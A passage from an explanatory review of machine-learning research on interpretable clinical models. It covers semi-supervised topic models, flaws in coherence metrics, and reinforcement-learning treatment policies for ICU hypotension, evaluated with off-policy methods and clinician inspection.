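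*A Joint Learning Approach for Semi-supervised Neural Topic Modeling* (Chiu, Mittal and colleagues, 2022), the other topic-model paper that credits the award, describes the label-indexed neural topic model. This model reverses the direction of supervision by starting from the label, and each label has its own set of topics. A neural network infers each document's mixture of topics. If a document has no label, a classifier estimates the probability of each possible label, and the model weights the labels' topics accordingly. The model can therefore also learn from unlabelled documents, which would be useful in medicine, where records are plentiful but confirmed outcomes are scarce.

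Chiu and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data and news articles. With 5% of the articles labelled, it sorted them into four subjects with 87.2% accuracy, compared with 86.2% for the same classifier trained alone. It also predicted the words of new articles better than an unsupervised neural model, except when it had few unlabelled articles to learn from. The researchers argue that tying topics to labels makes the topics more interpretable, which is plausible, but they report no human ratings.

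### What coherence measures

Ren and colleagues don't report any clinician ratings either. They highlighted by hand the words they expected to find in each topic, and otherwise relied on coherence. This is functionally-grounded evaluation. To justify coherence as a proxy, they cite a 2010 study that found normalised pointwise mutual information was the measure that best matched human judgement.

The researchers' own measure is unnormalised pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. The normalised version divides this by −log p(a, b), where p(a, b) is the probability that both words occur, so it can't exceed 1. Their scores of 2 and 3 are above that limit, and the formula in their appendix leaves out the division.

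This matters because the undivided version gives rarer pairs higher scores. Two diagnoses that always occur together score 0.69 if half of all patients have them, and 5.9 if only 10 patients in 3,804 do. A method that discards common words can therefore score higher without grouping the remaining words any better. Ren and colleagues also found that deleting the same words from the older models' topics after training gave them coherence scores similar to the new model's. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from which words are left. A shorter list without "films" and "just" may well be easier to read, but that is a smaller improvement than better groups. The size of the gain also differs between two versions of the paper. On the film reviews, coherence was roughly twice that of the prediction-constrained model in the workshop version, *Prediction Focused Topic Models for Electronic Health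 Records* (Ren, Kunes and Doshi-Velez, 2019), and four times as high in the full paper.

Even the properly normalised measure agrees only weakly with human judgement. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, recruited at least 15 online workers per topic to rate how related its words were or to spot a word that didn't belong. Across their tests, the correlation between automatic and human scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.48. Even the best automatic measures showed a difference between models about a fifth of the time when people saw none. They also tended to give obscure topics higher scores. Hoyle and colleagues warn that nobody had checked the normalised measure against human judgement when it counts words that appear together anywhere in the same document, as Ren and colleagues do. Chiu and colleagues judged their topics by perplexity, which an earlier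 experiment had found to correlate negatively with human judgement.

The human tests are also flawed, partly because the results depend on what the workers know. Only 23% of the workers found the intruder in a topic that included "bedroom", "taxes" and "broker", though the topic makes sense to anyone who knows that the newspaper prints property listings. Similarly, a neurologist would see why aphasia belongs with convulsions, but a layperson may not. Doogan and Buntine (2021) object in *Topic Model or Topic Twaddle?* that automatic measures imitate human tests that don't resemble the way people use topics. *Objectifying the Subjective* (2025) likewise separates coherence from interpretability and calls for an explicit account of the user.

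The main argument for automatic coherence scores is that they take less human effort. *Topic Modeling for Interpretable Text Classification From EHRs* calls human evaluation ideal but compares 3,210 models, far more than any clinician could read. A sensible compromise is to search with the automatic score and have people do the final check. In *Patient Triage by Topic Modeling of Referral Letters*, researchers used coherence and accuracy to choose one model, which human raters then evaluated. In *Temporal topic model for clinical pathway mining from electronic medical records*, three doctors scored the top 20 terms of every topic for relevance.

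A similar exercise looks feasible, since Ren and colleagues had three final models to compare on the autism records. The laboratory came closest to doing this in the 2020 depression study, where the psychiatrist Roy Perlis gave each topic a title. But Perlis was a co-author, and a clinician may be able to name a topic without finding it useful when choosing a drug.

### Topic models and language models

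By 2026 a clinician can also get a summary for one decision by naming it and asking a language model for the relevant parts of the record. The model can read free-text notes, which the laboratory's patient models left out, and it needs no labelled outcomes. For a patient with an unusual history, this is far more flexible than summarizing the record as a mixture of ten topics.

A topic model's main advantage is that clinicians can see each topic's weight in the prediction and so inspect the whole calculation. It can also reveal patterns across thousands of patients that nobody thought to ask about. A language model's summary may leave out something important without any sign of the omission. Showing that clinicians would choose better treatments with topics than with a written summary would still take an experiment in which they made the same decisions with each.

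The two approaches can also work together. *Predicting which patients with cancer will see a psychiatrist or counsellor* trained neural models on patients' first oncology consultation notes. To interpret a model across many patients, it combined a method that scores each word's influence on a prediction with BERTopic, which uses a language model to group documents into topics.

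## Treatment recommendations that clinicians can inspect

Two papers that credit the award pursue its aim of extending readable models to sequences of decisions. Both deal with hypotension (dangerously low blood pressure) in intensive care. Doctors treat it mainly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about which to use and when. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites one study that favours giving a vasopressor earlier and another that favours aggressive fluids first.

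### How a system learns a treatment rule

Reinforcement learning breaks this problem into four parts. The state is the available information about the patient at a given hour, such as blood pressure, urine output and recent drug doses. An action is a choice of treatment for that hour, such as a moderate dose of vasopressor and no fluids. The reward is a numerical score for what happens next. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities of actions, to each state. The system searches for the policy with the highest total reward over the whole stay, because extra fluid may raise blood pressure now but damage organs later.

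Every choice of reward has drawbacks. In the 2019 commentary *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson, Doshi-Velez and colleagues warn that a system rewarded only for reaching a blood pressure target may cause long-term harm by giving too much vasopressor. Rewarding survival avoids this, but survival is a single outcome that follows many decisions, so it is hard to tell which ones helped.

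### Estimating a policy's value from old records

A game-playing system can try out a policy millions of times, but doctors can't ethically try one on patients without some evidence that it may be better than current care. Researchers look for that evidence in the records of patients whom doctors treated using their own judgment, a method called off-policy evaluation.

The usual method, importance sampling, relies on the stays in which doctors did what the new policy would have done. Suppose the policy names one action for each state, and at each of ten decisions doctors chose that action half the time. The chance that a recorded stay matches the policy throughout is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. A database of 10,000 stays would contain about ten that match. One more death among those ten would raise the estimated death rate by ten percentage points.

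In general, each stay gets the weight

w = ∏ π_new(a|s) / π_doctors(a|s).

The product runs over every decision in the stay. The top of each fraction is the probability that the new policy would take the doctor's action a in state s, and the bottom is the probability that doctors take it. In the example, each matching stay gets a weight of 1,024 and every other stay gets zero. Researchers measure how much data remains with the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which equals the number of stays if the weights are equal and shrinks as a few stays come to hold most of the weight.

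For one sepsis policy, Gottesman and colleagues found an effective sample size of only a few dozen in a cohort of 3,855 patients. They expect records to be more reliable for refining existing practice than for discovering new treatments, because the effective sample size is larger for policies close to what doctors already do. Collecting more records may not help much because, as *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* points out, the additional patients may not have received the treatments in question either.

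An earlier paper, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018), tested several estimators on data from 19,275 sepsis patients. The learned policy seemed better than the doctors by one estimate, but that advantage disappeared with an estimator that didn't use a model of how patients respond to treatment. The researchers also evaluated policies of choosing doses at random and never treating anyone, and the median estimates for all the policies were fairly close.

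Simulating patients with a model gives steadier estimates, but they can be far too optimistic. In the same study, survival scored +100 and death −100, discounted by 5% for every four hours. If every patient survived a stay of average length, a policy would score about 50. The model's estimate for the learned policy was about 70, which would require every patient to survive and leave intensive care in less than half the usual time.

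### Hidden reasons for treatment

A large effective sample would not remove confounding. Severely ill sepsis patients may receive fluids earlier than others and die more often, so early fluids will look harmful unless the analysis accounts for how ill the patients were. Doctors also act on information that is not in the records. Gottesman and colleagues note that no statistical test can confirm that a dataset includes every factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

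Treatment recommendations also depend on how researchers summarise the recorded factors. In one experiment, they sorted patients' current measurements into 100 groups and learned a policy that treated each group as a state. They then repeated this four times with the same data and algorithm, but different random starting points for the sorting. The new policies matched the original on only 26% of treatment choices.

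Clinicians can easily recognise some bad policies when they see the recommendations. The 2018 paper describes policies that tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Most of those patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm calculated that minimal treatment, which doctors had rarely tried, might work better. Another system could only decide when to put a patient on a ventilator, and it chose ventilation more often than doctors did because it had no other treatment to choose. The problem disappeared when the researchers added more treatment options.

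These failures are the best argument for recommendations that clinicians can inspect. Gottesman and colleagues present interpretability as a fallback when quantitative evaluation can't show whether a policy is sound. They advise asking clinicians whether the summary of the patient leaves out anything important.

### Training a patient model for treatment

In *POPCORN*, Futoma, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2020) applied the laboratory's prediction-constrained training to treatment policies. They credit the CAREER award, although NSF's repository search doesn't return the paper.

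Their model assumes that each patient is in one of a few hidden conditions, which the measurements reveal imperfectly. The standard approach has two stages. It finds the conditions that best describe the measurements, then looks for a good policy. This has the same weakness as an ordinary topic model, because the strongest patterns may have nothing to do with treatment. POPCORN does both at once by maximising

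log p(measurements | actions) + λV(policy).

V is the policy's value, estimated by importance sampling, and λ sets its weight. The method reduces to the two-stage approach when λ = 0, and when λ is very large, how well the model describes patients no longer matters.

The researchers first tested POPCORN on a puzzle in which a player listens to work out which of two doors hides a tiger. They added a second signal that was less noisy than the useful one but irrelevant to the tiger's location, and they limited the model to two hidden states. POPCORN made much better choices than the two-stage method, which described the signals best but failed at choosing a door.

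For hypotension, they used 10,142 stays from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The model used nine vital signs and laboratory measurements, five hidden conditions and, for each hour, 20 possible combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Rewards were highest when the next mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) was at least 65 mmHg, a common target.

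POPCORN's policies had higher estimated values than the two-stage policies. The model also described patients far better than one trained only to maximise V, which forecast blood pressures and urine output well outside the range of the data. Futoma and colleagues conclude that it may be possible to learn a policy on par with clinicians or slightly better.

The evidence for this cautious conclusion is still thin. The value estimates initially varied too much to be usable, so the researchers penalised policies with a small effective sample size and barred any action that doctors took less than 3% of the time in similar situations. Zhang and colleagues later cited POPCORN when they wrote that recent attempts on the same data had effective sample sizes of a few hundred stays or fewer. A stay could include up to 71 decisions, and even a policy that matched doctors 90% of the time at each one would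 match them throughout only about 1 in 1,800 stays of that length.

The reward also resembles the kind the 2019 guidelines warned about. Futoma and colleagues designed it with a critical care physician and made it penalize low blood pressure less in patients with adequate urine output, but it doesn't count later harm from the drugs.

### Nineteen situations in which doctors disagree

Zhang and colleagues reduced the number of decisions instead. Their framework makes recommendations only where doctors had treated similar patients differently, and otherwise leaves care as it was. It works as follows:

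1. A classifier picks the 20 variables that best predict which treatment a patient received, and clinicians add others they consider important. A second classifier learns how much each variable should count when comparing patients.
2. The method looks for decision points, where at least two treatments were each common among very similar patients. A treatment qualifies if at least 20 of those patients received it.
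3. It groups the decision points into decision regions. If the patients in a group who received different treatments also differed too much on some measurement, it splits the group, since that difference might explain the doctors' choices.
4. It removes the rest of each stay and counts how often each treatment in a region led to each other region, to survival or to death.
5. It calculates which treatment in each region gives the highest total reward, assuming that the patient also receives the best treatment in later regions.

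The researchers used data from 15,653 MIMIC-III stays. In the three-quarters of stays used for training, they reduced 102,844 hourly time points with low blood pressure to 19 decision regions. They considered only four options: no treatment, fluids, vasopressors or both. They left out doses, which makes the recommendations easier to read but less useful at the bedside.

With fewer decisions, a policy and a doctor have fewer opportunities to disagree. The researchers trained three policies with different rewards and scored them all the same way, subtracting points for low blood pressure during the stay and one point for death.

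| Policy | Estimated score (closer to 0 is better) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice | −0.67 | 1,000 |
| Rewarded for blood pressure | −0.44 | 771 |
| Rewarded for lower estimated risk of death | −0.48 | 785 |
| Rewarded for survival | −0.30 | 705 |

Current practice always matches itself, so its effective sample size should equal the number of stays in each evaluation, which was probably about 1,000. The learned policies' effective sample sizes were more than 70% of that, a large improvement over POPCORN.

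About 11% of patients in the dataset died. If the death rate was similar in the stays used for evaluation, preventing every death would improve the score by about 0.11. The policy rewarded for survival improved it by 0.37, so most of the estimated gain must come from higher blood pressure, and the gain doesn't mean that many more patients would survive. The researchers also capped the largest weights, which makes the estimates more stable but adds some bias.

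Besides the CAREER award, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a second NSF grant.

### What the inspection found

Clinicians gave feedback on the framework over several rounds, which led the researchers to add variables and to concentrate on patients whose mean arterial pressure was below 65 mmHg. The estimated gain for the policy rewarded for survival rose from 0.15 in an earlier round to 0.37 in the last. Zhang and colleagues judged the individual regions themselves. They report no independent panel and don't say how many clinicians took part.

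The authors thought some recommendations made sense. In region 2, patients had borderline low blood pressure, and their other measurements were mostly unremarkable. Doctors tended to give vasopressors, but two of the three policies recommended no treatment. The authors thought this more conservative approach might be reasonable.

In regions 6 and 7, the policies recommended both fluids and vasopressors for patients who had already received high doses. Patients in region 6 also needed a lot of oxygen, and doctors may have held back fluids to keep fluid out of the lungs. The researchers suspected that the system gave too little weight to earlier doses and called for further investigation.

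The most worrying cases were regions 17 and 18, which contained the patients with the most severe hypotension. Two of the policies recommended no treatment for these patients. Any treatment may have been futile, according to the study, but the recommendation is uncomfortably similar to the error in the 2018 paper. The cause may be different, since doctors really had left some of these patients untreated. If they did so because they correctly expected the low blood pressure to pass quickly, withholding treatment would look better than it was.

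The researchers read the progress notes of 50 patients to find out why doctors had departed from the recommendations. The notes contained plans such as "wean vasopressor as tolerated" but no reasons for particular actions, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the doctors had information that the system lacked.

### The limits of expert approval

A wrong recommendation is harder for clinicians to catch when it sounds reasonable, especially if the evidence on treatment conflicts. Zhang and colleagues' policies generally recommend less treatment, and the researchers consider this plausible because recent studies suggest that fluids may be overused in intensive care. If the policies had recommended more vasopressors instead, a reviewer could have defended them by citing the study that favours giving vasopressors earlier.

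A chart of outcomes can also mislead an expert when the groups are small. In the regions inspected, at least two treatments had ten or more patients each. If two treatments have the same underlying death rate of 20% and ten patients each, then about a quarter of the time one group will have at least three deaths and the other at most one. A clinician could easily think of a medical reason for that chance difference.

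Agreement with clinicians is weak evidence that a policy helps patients. Doctors gave no treatment at about 85% of the time points in the POPCORN data, so a policy could agree with them most of the time by never recommending treatment. A policy that copied them perfectly would have a high effective sample size but wouldn't improve care.

A better test of how well clinicians can inspect recommendations would mix deliberately wrong ones with the real ones and count how many of each they reject. Zhang and colleagues didn't do this, so their study shows that experts can question the policies, but not how often they would catch a mistake. The judges who misread counterfactual explanations are a reason not to assume that experts would catch mistakes.

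### Progress towards the bedside

Reviewers still write mainly about the field's potential. *Beyond Prediction* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning could move healthcare AI from estimating risks to improving decisions, and says newer algorithms have made learned policies more stable and reliable. Some of these algorithms discourage actions that are rare in the data. That should help with the 2018 error about the sickest patients, but it can't show why a doctor chose a common treatment.

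*Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* (2024) gives a more pessimistic assessment. It reports that researchers have mostly used such models to generate hypotheses, and describes bedside decision support as "still a long way off". Neither of the laboratory's hypotension papers reports a prospective trial, in which clinicians would use the recommendations on new patients. Zhang and colleagues propose prospective testing as a later step. They think that if it succeeded, hospitals could write up the recommendations as guidelines that need no computer at the bedside.

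*Strategically Linked Decisions in Long-Term Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Hüyük and Doshi-Velez, 2025) identifies another risk in letting clinicians choose which recommendations to follow, because some actions are worthwhile only if a particular later action follows. The paper measures the link between two actions by how much the probability of the first drops when the planner has to plan without the second.

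In Hüyük and Doshi-Velez's simplest example, a person makes two decisions and currently earns 1 point for each, or 2 in total. A better plan earns 0.5 on the first and 2.5 on the second, or 3 in total. Someone who adopts only the first half of the plan earns 0.5 and then 1, or 1.5 in total, which is worse than changing nothing. The link score is 1, the maximum, because a planner who couldn't take the second step would never take the first. They report that telling decision-makers about such links improved results on average and in the worst case.

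The hypotension framework may have this problem because it calculates the best treatment in one region by assuming that the patient will get the recommended treatment in the next. A clinician who accepts the advice for region 6 but rejects it for region 17 is no longer following the policy that the researchers evaluated. Researchers would have to exclude the rejected recommendations and recalculate the rest before acting on an inspection's results.
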